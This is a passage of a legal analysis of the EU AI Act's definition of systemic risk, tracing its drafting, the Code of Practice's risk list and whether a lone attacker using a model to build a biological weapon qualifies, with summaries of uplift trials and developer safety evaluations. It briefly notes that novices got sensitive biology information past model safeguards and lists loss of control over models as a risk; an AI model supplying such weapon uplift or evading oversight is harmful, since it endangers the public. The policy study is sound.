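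An early definition of systemic risk appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 28 November. It requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with the potential for serious negative impact on "products, capital and services" and on society as a whole. The definition does not mention reach or propagation, but reach was a separate ground for classification. A model qualified if it had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The draft presumed such an impact if the model had at least 10,000 registered business users. The compute presumption began at 10²⁶ operations.

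That draft would have reversed the outcomes for the two invented models. Birch, with 30,000 business users, would have met the presumption about reach, and its provider would have had to notify the Commission. Alder, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been below the compute threshold.

Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December and apparently the fourth version of a Commission text, no longer listed reach as a ground for classification. The deletion left an outdated cross-reference. The remaining point (b) allows a decision that a model has capabilities or impact equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", although the old point (b), on reach, had gone. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the next day that the number of business users had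 become one of the criteria for designation.

The definition now required "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", wording taken from the deleted test. The draft also added an ending about risks or effects that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". This wording lasted through the political agreement of 8 December and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January that presented the final compromise. By then the text had leaked, and all 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024).

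The wording changed once more before the Parliament voted on 13 March. The version it adopted, which the Council of the European Union (2024) circulated to its delegations, matches the text published in the Official Journal on 12 July.

| Part of the definition | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 and 26 January 2024 | 13 March 2024 and published Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | systemic risk at Union level | systemic risk at Union level | systemic risk |
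| Capabilities | specific to high-impact capabilities | the same | the same |
| Market | serious negative impact on "products, capital and services" | significant impact on the internal market | significant impact on the Union market |
| Reach | absent | required: "due to its reach" | first alternative: "due to their reach" |
| Harmful effects | society as a whole, including national security, public policy and public health | also required: "and with" negative effects | second alternative: "or due to" negative effects |
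| Spread | absent | "propagated at scale across the value chain" | the same |

The change from "and with" to "or due to" matters most for the lone attacker. The January wording required a risk to have both an impact due to reach and harmful effects, and Alder, with its 900 users, would almost certainly not have met that test.

None of these drafts includes a reason for the change. The January note left the text open to revision by the institutions' lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws in every language but are not supposed to alter their substance. Part of the sentence did need repair. In November "its reach" plainly meant the model's reach, but in the December definition "its" most likely referred to "risk", and it is odd for a risk to have users. Changing the phrase to "their reach" fixed that. The change to "or" may have had a separate purpose, to match the classification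 rules, which already treated advanced capabilities as sufficient without wide use. A definition that required reach would have fitted those rules badly. This is a guess, but it would explain the final text.

The earlier wording also affects how to read the propagation clause. Because that wording required reach, a clause requiring only that a model could end up in many products would have added little. One could infer that the drafters meant something more, such as harm that spreads after it occurs. But the two conditions need not have overlapped completely. A model can reach millions of people through its provider's own chat service without any other firm building on it, so the clause might have concerned how a model reaches people rather than how many it reaches. The Court of Justice sometimes uses drafting history to interpret EU law, but an unexplained change in a draft is weak evidence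 of what the legislators intended.

### Where each phrase probably came from

The definition's clearest borrowing from the DSA is the phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Three of the four categories in the DSA's Article 34 open with almost the same words, "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", and they cover fundamental rights, public security and public health, all of which appear in Article 3(65). The AI Act's drafters added "reasonably", which is common in product-safety law. The recital in the December draft also refers to the dissemination of illegal content, the first category in the DSA, so the drafters seem to have put the DSA's word for spread, "dissemination", in the recital.

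Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, sees the DSA's influence mainly in the AI Act's structure. Both laws impose general duties on all providers and heavier ones on a top group. The provider's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, whereas a company that disputes its designation under the DSA has to go to court. Kutterer finds no substantial departure from the AI Act's risk-based approach, and does not attribute the definition's words about propagation to the DSA or the Digital Markets Act.

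The reach condition came from the third tier, and through it from platform law. The capability condition came from the debate about frontier models. According to Kutterer, the idea of using compute to identify these models came from proposals by AI governance researchers, which have no connection with platforms or banks.

"Value chain" was already part of the AI Act's own vocabulary. The presidency note of 28 November describes the negotiators' aim as a fairer division of responsibilities among "the actors in the AI value chain". Its draft article on codes of practice also refers to how systemic risks might "emerge and materialize along the AI value chain". That phrase closely matches the wording that entered the definition by 6 December and concerns the same risks, so it is the best candidate for the source. The phrase is also broad enough to include a risk that emerges in a downstream product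 and causes harm only there.

The source of "propagated" is less clear. Financial literature and broader studies of risk use the word for shocks. Carey quotes a 2003 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on how technological connections multiply the channels "through which accidents, diseases or malevolent actions can propagate". That sense covers a single accident or malicious act, so it would help most in applying the definition to a lone attacker. But nothing in the drafts links the AI Act to the report.

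The November definition comes closest to financial law. Its "potential to cause serious negative impact" resembles the 2010 definition's "potential to have serious negative consequences". Both cover economic harm, but the draft also covers harm to society as a whole. If the drafters borrowed this wording, they had dropped it by 6 December, when "propagated" first appears in these texts. The drafts do not show who suggested "propagated" or why.

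Recital 110's warning that "a particular event could lead to a chain reaction" appears in almost identical words in the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023. The code also contains the recital's wording on lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The recital refers to such sources in general terms as "international approaches". The strongest textual support for covering one-off harms therefore came from an international document on advanced AI rather than from platform or financial law.

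### Horizontal and vertical spread

Hacker and colleagues accept that both the DSA and the AI Act involve reach. They see it as horizontal in the DSA, among a platform's users, and vertical in the AI Act, from a model into the products built on it.

For example, suppose a user posts a false claim that a city's tap water is poisonous. The claim spreads horizontally as other users share it and the platform's recommendation system promotes it, and by evening two million people have read it. Now suppose a model misreads decimal commas in drug doses, and forty firms have sold software built on that model to 600 hospitals. The error spreads vertically, reaching every hospital through the product without doctors or patients needing to pass it on.

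The distinction explains why the DSA does not need the concept of a value chain in its rules on systemic risk. A platform connects its users directly, so harm can spread without passing through other firms' products. The distinction also makes it unlikely that the drafters of Article 3(65) simply had platforms in mind.

Palumbo reaches a similar conclusion from the rules on designation. Platforms are systemic because of their reach, while models are systemic because of both their capabilities and their reach, so a provider can create systemic risks even with few customers. Palumbo thinks the two laws differ in how risks propagate, but that "systemic" refers to similar large-scale effects on society in both. But the argument about small customer bases depends on the classification rules, and it does not explain how a risk from a provider with few customers meets the condition of propagation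 at scale.

Vertical spread may bring the capability to a lone attacker, but the harm that follows may not spread in either direction, so neither direction describes that harm very well.

The two kinds of spread often combine. A social network might build a model into its posting tools, and the model's faults would then pass down into the network and across it as users share the results. Hacker and colleagues argue that a biased or harmful output may do far more damage once recommendation algorithms amplify it, and give as an example sexualised images that the chatbot Grok produced on the platform X. A model used by a single enormous platform would have spread across the value chain to only one customer if just the first step counts, but to millions if the chain includes the platform's users, as the people who use the finished product.

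### Recital 118 and models inside platforms

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to an AI model built into a very large platform or search engine. The corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model. Palumbo takes this as recognition that the same measures can sometimes address systemic risks under both laws.

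The exception would be pointless if the DSA already covered every systemic risk in the AI Act's sense. For example, suppose a company runs a search engine with 60 million users and also sells the model behind it to 300 software firms. Its DSA assessment concerns the search engine and need not examine what the model does inside the other firms' products, where vertical spread happens. On a sensible reading, the presumption therefore extends only to the model's use in the search engine.

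A lone misuser might also ask the search engine's built-in assistant for help with a pathogen. That risk may well come under the DSA, which covers public health, public security and how people use the service, and does not require the risk to propagate through a value chain. A provider could then argue that its yearly DSA assessment also satisfies the AI Act. But an assessment that concentrates on illegal posts and recommendation systems may never test the model's knowledge of pathogens, and the presumption would be a poor substitute for the evaluations that Article 55 requires.

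Hacker and colleagues accept the presumption only if the DSA assessment covers how models and platforms reinforce each other's risks. They want platforms to reassess their existing risks whenever they add a model, and providers to reassess a model's risks in the setting where it will run. To assess the conversational AI in its search engine Bing, for instance, Microsoft would have to test the model and also study how adding it to search changes the way people find information.

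The presumption also has two legal weaknesses. It appears only in a recital of the AI Act, and the recital does not specify whose duties it covers when a platform uses another company's model. In that case, the platform has carried out the DSA assessment, but the duty under Article 55 belongs to the model's provider, which may never have seen the assessment.

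## How the Code of Practice turns the definition into a test

A company about to release a model has to know which risks to test for, so providers could not wait for a court to interpret Article 3(65). On 10 July 2025 the Commission published the Code of Practice, which gave them a procedure for identifying those risks and a short list of risks to assess whatever the procedure finds.

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code, and over nine months they took comments from hundreds of people in companies, universities and civil society. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on the safety and security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models.

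### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing by a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, describes the Code as the default way to show compliance. According to the chapter's statement of objectives, however, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and under a recital in the Digital Omnibus of 2026, such codes do not create a presumption of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the Code's effect when it writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. Signing gives a company a method that the regulator already knows, so any dispute will probably be about whether the company followed it.

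By July 2025, according to CSET, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI had voiced support for the Code, and Meta had announced that it would not sign. Meta objected that the Code went far beyond the Act. The list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August included all four supporters, as well as Amazon and Microsoft. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter.

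The Code cannot widen the Act, even for companies that sign it. Article 56 allows codes of practice to identify the type and nature of systemic risks, not to change the definition. Under the chapter's recital on interpretation, signatories must read the list of risks in light of Article 3(65) when in doubt. In an information box in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, the AI Office wrote that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they sign. It suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead, but the list stayed in the Code.

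If the Court of Justice ruled that an attack by one person can never be a systemic risk, the Code's signatories would still have promised to assess the risk of such attacks, but the Commission could hardly fine them under Article 55 if they stopped assessing it.

### The procedure in Measure 2.1

Under Measure 2.1 of the chapter, a signatory identifies a model's systemic risks partly through its own analysis and partly from a fixed list. It has to do this before placing the model on the market, so it must judge how a harm might spread before the model has any customers.

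The company first lists risks that the model could pose and that might be systemic. Appendix 1 sorts them into five types, matching the interests that Article 3(65) protects: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, privacy, non-discrimination, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

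The company must also consider serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It must therefore consider a death it had to report as a serious incident when it next draws up its list, even if the harm could not spread.

The provider then analyses the nature of each risk and its sources. Appendix 1 names 14 capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk, 10 propensities (tendencies such as bias or making things up) and 13 other factors. Several of the other factors affect the risk from a lone misuser, including how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails and how many people have the means and motive to misuse it. The number of users is also one of the 13.

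The company uses this analysis to decide which risks on its list are systemic. It then adds the four specified systemic risks, whatever the analysis showed.

### Essential and contributing characteristics

To analyse the nature of a risk, signatories use two sets of characteristics. Three are essential:

- the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities
- it has a significant impact on the Union market
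- "said impact" can be propagated at scale across the value chain

Six are contributing:

- capability-dependent: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge only at the frontier
- reach-dependent: the risk grows with the model's reach
- high velocity: the harm can happen faster than people can respond
- compounding or cascading: the risk can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks
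- difficult or impossible to reverse
- asymmetric impact: a small number of actors or events can trigger the risk, with an impact out of proportion to their number

The Code does not explain how to weigh the contributing characteristics or how many of them a risk must have. Calling the other three characteristics "essential" implies that a risk lacking any of them is not systemic, even if it has all six contributing characteristics.

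Asymmetric impact comes closest to describing a lone misuser. Suppose one person uses a model's advice to contaminate a reservoir, and 20,000 people fall ill. The impact would be asymmetric, unlike that of 20,000 fraudsters who each used the model to cheat one victim. Asymmetry counts towards treating the risk as systemic, but the company would still have to find that the impact could spread at scale across the value chain, which is not obvious for a contaminated reservoir.

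The two lists are some evidence of what the drafters took propagation to mean. Chain reactions and wide reach are both contributing characteristics, so if propagation at scale meant either of them, the drafters would have made the same thing both essential and optional. That leaves the copying reading, in which a capability or flaw travels with the model into the products built on it. But the phrase "said impact" is evidence against this reading, because it makes the impact the thing that must spread. The Code agrees on this with the German text of the Act, but not with the French, where the risk must spread. The drafters may not have noticed the difference.

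The choice matters for any risk that is not on the fixed list. Suppose the 12 engineering firms that license Alder each use it to run a railway's signals, and an error on one line causes a collision that kills thirty people. Appendix 1 includes major accidents among its examples, so Alder's provider has to consider the risk. The sources of the risk include the ability to control physical systems and a lack of reliability, both named in the appendix. The harm would be sudden, irreversible and asymmetric. If older models could not have run the signals, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the impact is arguably significant.

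The outcome then depends on propagation. Under the Code's wording, the provider could defensibly exclude the risk on the grounds that a collision on one line stays on that line, or keep it on the grounds that the same error might occur on all 12 railways.

### The four specified systemic risks

A signatory cannot use such an argument against the four risks in Appendix 1.4:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors
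- loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

According to the appendix, the list is based on the types, nature and sources of systemic risk, and on international approaches. The drafters must therefore have thought that all four listed risks could meet the essential characteristics, including propagation, but the appendix does not explain how.

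For signatories, the list largely settles that the risk from a single misuser counts. A company cannot exclude the risk of a biological attack by one person on the ground that such an attack would not spread through a value chain. It may well conclude that the risk is tiny, but it first has to write scenarios for the risk, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

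The four entries differ in how much harm they require. The entry on weapons sets no minimum, and because it covers accidents as well as attacks, it can include a single laboratory mistake. The entry on loss of control refers to "a model", so the failure of one model seems to be enough. The entry on cyber offence is narrower. It would probably cover one person using a model to shut down a power grid, but it would not cover someone breaking into a dentist's booking system. The entry on manipulation might cover deceiving a few ministers, but it would not cover deceiving a neighbour.

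A provider that has not signed the Code can argue from the words of Article 3(65) that a one-off attack does not propagate. The Code would still have some influence, because CSET expects it to signal how much depth and rigour regulators want from companies that comply another way. The Commission could also argue that assessing these four risks is clearly feasible, since most leading Western developers have agreed to do it. But feasibility does not establish that the Act requires the assessment, and a court might give little weight to a voluntary document that the provider had declined to sign.

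### How the list changed between drafts

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code in November 2024. It listed six risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. The third draft, of March 2025, listed four, as does the final Code.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence; weapons; loss of control; manipulation | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
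| Large-scale discrimination | compulsory | compulsory | optional | an example for the provider's own analysis |
| Automated AI research | compulsory | no separate entry | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Other risks | signatories may identify them | signatories must consider a list of them | signatories must select those that are foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | signatories must list and analyse them, then decide |

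Automated AI research, the use of models to speed up the development of further models, remained in part. The December draft made it part of "loss of human oversight". The final Code mentions the autonomous creation or improvement of AI under loss of control, and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk.

Other changes affect one-off harms more directly. The November draft's entry on cyber offence covered offensive capabilities such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the December draft added the condition that attacks be large-scale and sophisticated. The entry on weapons covered only attacks in both drafts, and the final version added accidents. The December draft also had signatories consider harm from a model's malfunction, and "single points of failures" where whole systems rely on a small number of models. The final examples include major accidents and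 risks to critical infrastructure, but not malfunction or single points of failure. Omitting the latter is a pity, because it is one of the few cases in which one model's fault plainly would spread through the value chain.

The drafters also changed how they described the actors behind a risk. The November draft lists individuals among the actors who might drive a systemic risk, alongside states, groups and autonomous AI agents. In December the drafters replaced this with asymmetric impact, which then referred to "small groups of actors". The final wording, "a small number of actors", more easily includes one person.

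Propagation became a criterion late in the drafting. In November the drafters asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. In December they gave their own first answer, reproducing Article 3(65) in full and drawing three considerations from it: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact, and reach or negative effects. These did not include the clause about propagation across the value chain. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required signatories to select any further systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, "provided that" the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. That measure, on selecting risks, did not mention propagation either. By July propagation had become an essential characteristic. The drafters may have wanted the Code to match the statute more closely, which would explain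 why they added the requirement without explaining how to apply it.

### What the chairs thought the definition was about

In a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting describe the "core component" of the definition as specificity to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They therefore wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. The statement does not mention propagation.

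The chairs were worried that the compute threshold would soon cover far more companies than that. Carey estimates that around twenty-five models were above 10²⁵ operations in 2025, and the chairs cite estimates that there will be hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest their classification, and explore thresholds based on something other than compute. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

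The chairs had no authority to interpret the Act, so a court need not follow them. But their statement helps to explain the list. If risks were selected mainly for specificity, that would explain why the list kept the risk of a lone attacker with a weapon and dropped discrimination, which much weaker models also produce.

### The missing fundamental rights

The removal of discrimination from the compulsory list drew the most criticism from civil society. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, had asked the drafters to broaden the entry on discrimination and considered the words "large-scale" unnecessary. It argued that they were giving too much weight to the potentially catastrophic scope of theoretical risks, when evidence of bias in current models was already serious.

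CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the March draft would require signatories to assess only risks strictly emerging from high-impact capabilities. Recital 110 refers to international approaches that count bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as risks. CDT argued that the most advanced models will amplify existing risks through their unprecedented scale as well as their new abilities. A joint letter from civil society organisations, published by CDT (2025), said that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified, and that the provider could refuse to share information about other risks with European firms building on its model.

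The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow a law that the legislators had agreed. For example, the letter warned that if a leading provider's model adopted more extreme political positions or facilitated election manipulation, it could deeply disrupt Europe's economy and democracy as more people come to rely on AI.

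This legal point is correct but limited. If some form of discrimination meets the definition in Article 3(65), a provider has to assess it under Article 55 whether or not the Code lists it. According to the preamble of the March draft, gaps in the Code would not relieve providers of this duty.

The final Code also partly addressed the critics' objections. The March draft listed risks to fundamental rights among the "other types of risks for potential consideration". Under Measure 2.1 of the final Code, they are one of the five types that every signatory must consider, and the examples it must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. A provider that finds such a risk to be systemic must then analyse and mitigate it like any other systemic risk.

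But few of these risks are likely to get through the analysis, because a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and older models are biased too. Discrimination would more easily meet the propagation requirement. The December draft describes discriminatory patterns passing from a model to "many downstream systems", which is as clear an example of spread through the value chain as any version of the Code contains. The risk of an attack by one person can easily be specific to the frontier but is hard to describe as propagating. The drafters put that risk on the compulsory list, which exempts it from a test it might have failed, but they did not do the same for discrimination.

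### Who decides what counts as systemic

Carey sees the treatment of fundamental rights as a symptom of a wider problem. In Carey's view, the Act leaves the meaning of systemic risk so open that model developers end up deciding what it covers through their own evaluations and risk assessments, and they will tend to keep the risks they can quantify and model technically. The developers also took part in the consultations on the Code, so the companies that create the risks helped shape their own duties.

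The best answer to Carey, who was writing about the March draft, is that under the final Code a provider makes only the first decision. It has no say over the four specified risks. For the rest, it must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. For example, if the AI Office warned that models like Alder had been making errors in railway signalling, the provider would have to consider that warning in its analysis. It must also send the AI Office a report documenting how it identified and assessed the risks, which the Commission can now check using its enforcement powers. As for the bias towards what is measurable, even the March draft required qualitative estimates where numbers would be inadequate.

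This answer relies on the AI Office having enough people to check the reports. In July 2025 the chairs recommended that its AI safety unit grow to 100 staff. CSET points out that signatories publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions, so outsiders can do little of the checking. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though they must do so in advance. If Alder's provider decided that a railway accident could not propagate at scale, and nobody at the AI Office objected, the public might never learn that the question had come up.

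## One person using a model to build a biological weapon

Signatories to the Code do not have to decide whether a biological attack by one person propagates, because the Code has a fixed list of systemic risks. A provider that has not signed must still apply the definition in Article 3(65) itself, and an attack of this kind is probably the hardest case for that wording.

Suppose someone with a science degree, working alone, pays €20 a month for an AI assistant sold by one of 300 firms that have built products on the same model. Over several weeks, the subscriber uses the assistant to work out how to make a dangerous pathogen, then makes it and releases it in a city. None of the firms or their other customers have done anything wrong.

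Whether this risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task compared with other available tools.

### Trials with and without a model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

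Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With only nine finishers, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on completion. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

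Participants with models needed far more than one conversation. They sent about 23 prompts a day, and on one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared OpenAI's o1 model plus the internet with the internet alone. It had ten participants and found no statistically significant difference.

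Results on computer-based tasks look very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. On three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the tasks were test questions and design exercises, with no laboratory work.

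According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities in early 2025, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. The laboratory trial was run to test this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also cites a demonstration that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, so the 2025 trial may understate what newer models can do.

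### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish a system card with a major release, describing the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

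In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model passes the lower threshold, but it treats this model as if it does. It concludes that the model does not cross the higher threshold. Specialists used the model to plan catastrophic attacks and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means specific advice that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

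Reviewers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into later steps. That matters for the subscriber in the example, who has nobody to ask whether an answer is wrong.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November card for the next version. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below the higher threshold, but is not convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, wants Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments.

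The exercises quoted from these two cards had no comparison group working without a model, but a virology trial for the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview did. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of that card, the control group scored 0.27 on average, and participants using Mythos Preview as an agent scored 0.68. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6.

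In July 2025 OpenAI also treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help.

### Is the risk specific to the most advanced models?

Most of these trials compare a model with the internet, which is the wrong comparison for Article 3(65). On the level reading, which Hacker and colleagues think prevails, the comparison is between the most advanced models and less advanced ones. Even a large gain over the internet would not make the risk specific if a much older model gave the same gain.

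If the models of mid-2025 added little to a novice's chances, as the weak laboratory results suggest, they set a low baseline that a later model can more easily stand out from. The trial therefore can't show whether the risk from a 2026 model is specific. Finding out would require repeating the trial with current models and keeping one group on the old ones.

The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is closer to what is needed to apply the Act. Users of Mythos Preview, the newer model, made about a third fewer critical errors. Opus 4.6 was already a capable model, so the difference from models well behind the frontier may be larger. However, the comparison covered only work on paper, not laboratory work.

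Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a small trial, run before Beam's release, of whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The rubric listed 14 things a workable plan should contain. Reflection says the study was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work, so it is weak evidence about either model.

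Reflection set out to measure Beam's marginal risk, meaning the danger its release would add to what already exists. A provider could use the same method to argue that its model poses no specific risk because a rival's model helps an attacker just as much. That comparison is sensible before a release, but it is a poor argument under Article 3(65). If both models are among the most advanced, the Act compares them with models outside that group, so both can qualify even if they are equally dangerous.

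Risk also does not rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. If the likelihood started at 1 per cent a year and an outbreak would kill 200,000 people, doubling the likelihood would raise the expected toll from 2,000 deaths a year to 4,000, which is still a marked increase.

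On this evidence, the risk is probably specific to the most advanced models, though the evidence mostly concerns planning and troubleshooting. It is thinner for chemical weapons. In either case, a provider would be unwise to wait for proof, because Article 3(65) covers effects that are "reasonably foreseeable". The lack of demonstrated uplift is also a poor reason to skip an evaluation, since the evaluation tests for uplift.

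The impact question is much easier, because a serious outbreak would harm public health, which the definition names, and no minimum number of users applies to that kind of impact. An outbreak would also affect the market in the economic sense, as Covid-19 did in the spring of 2020, when several member states closed borders and restricted exports of protective equipment. A chemical attack might harm fewer people, so the model's provider would have more room to dispute whether the impact is significant.

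### A contagious harm and a local one

If each person who catches the disease infects two others, a single case becomes 2,047 after ten rounds. The disease spreads through households, trains and offices, and none of the later infections requires the model, the assistant or the firm that sold it. Some of the people who fall ill will use products built on the model, but that has nothing to do with how they caught the disease.

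So the harm spreads at scale, as the third of the four questions requires, but not through the value chain, as the fourth requires. The direct harm from a chemical attack does not spread, and the number of victims depends on how many people were nearby.

The difference does not exactly match the one between biology and chemistry, because anthrax is a biological agent but hardly ever passes from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, all exposed to the spores, and started no epidemic. The table shows which of three things might spread in each of the three kinds of attack.

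| What might spread | Contagious disease | Anthrax | Poison gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm, from one victim to others | yes | hardly ever | no |
| The harm, through the value chain | no | no | no |
| Access to the model's help, through the value chain | yes | yes | yes |

If the definition required harm to spread between victims, a provider would have to assess whether its model helps with contagious diseases but could ignore whether it helps with nerve gas. If it required harm to spread through the value chain, it would exclude all three attacks, as well as a pandemic that killed millions. Neither result fits Recital 110, which lists chemical and biological weapons together.

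Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for systemic risk: the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual injuries, irreversibility, and complexity that lets effects cascade. A pandemic would meet all four, while a gas attack confined to one station would meet few. But they trace systemic risk to widely adopted models, several models failing together, and models built into platforms or institutions. One person misusing a model doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, even though the paper gives help with chemical and biological weapons as its example of a risk that can be specific to frontier models.

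### The argument that access is what propagates

The best argument for including the lone attacker builds on the copying reading, under which a capability spreads with the model into the products that contain it. Article 3(65) defines a risk, not an event, and each new product gives someone with bad intentions another place to ask for help. The probability of an attack therefore rises as the model moves down the value chain, and so does the risk, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

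Suppose one user in ten million would seriously try to make a biological weapon. Among the 900 users of Alder, the invented model with 12 customers, the expected number of such people is about 0.0001. If 300 firms built on Alder and reached 50 million people, it would be five. Each of the five might act alone and harm only one city, but the danger would have grown because more people could use the model.

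Safeguards complicate this, because a provider can distribute a model without distributing everything it can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and is available to all users, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. If the safeguards worked perfectly, the help a weapon-maker needs would reach only approved organisations.

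Safeguards don't work perfectly, and the provider can also change them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the earlier Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been right, since blocks that stop ordinary biologists also do harm. But it means what reaches the public depends partly on a setting, and the Act covers risks that "can be" propagated, not only those that currently are.

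### The objection that this excludes almost nothing

If propagation means the spread of access to a model, any widely sold model meets the requirement. Other firms can build any general-purpose model into their products, which spreads its knowledge of grammar and recipes as easily as its knowledge of pathogens. The Code calls propagation an essential characteristic of systemic risk, which would be a strange description of something that every model under consideration has.

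A provider could take the objection further. Shops sell kitchen knives at enormous scale, and every sale gives another person the means to stab someone, yet nobody would say that a stabbing propagates through the knife trade. Only the opportunity spreads. The provider could argue that "systemic" must mean more than many separate opportunities for separate crimes, and that the legislators added the clause to insist on this.

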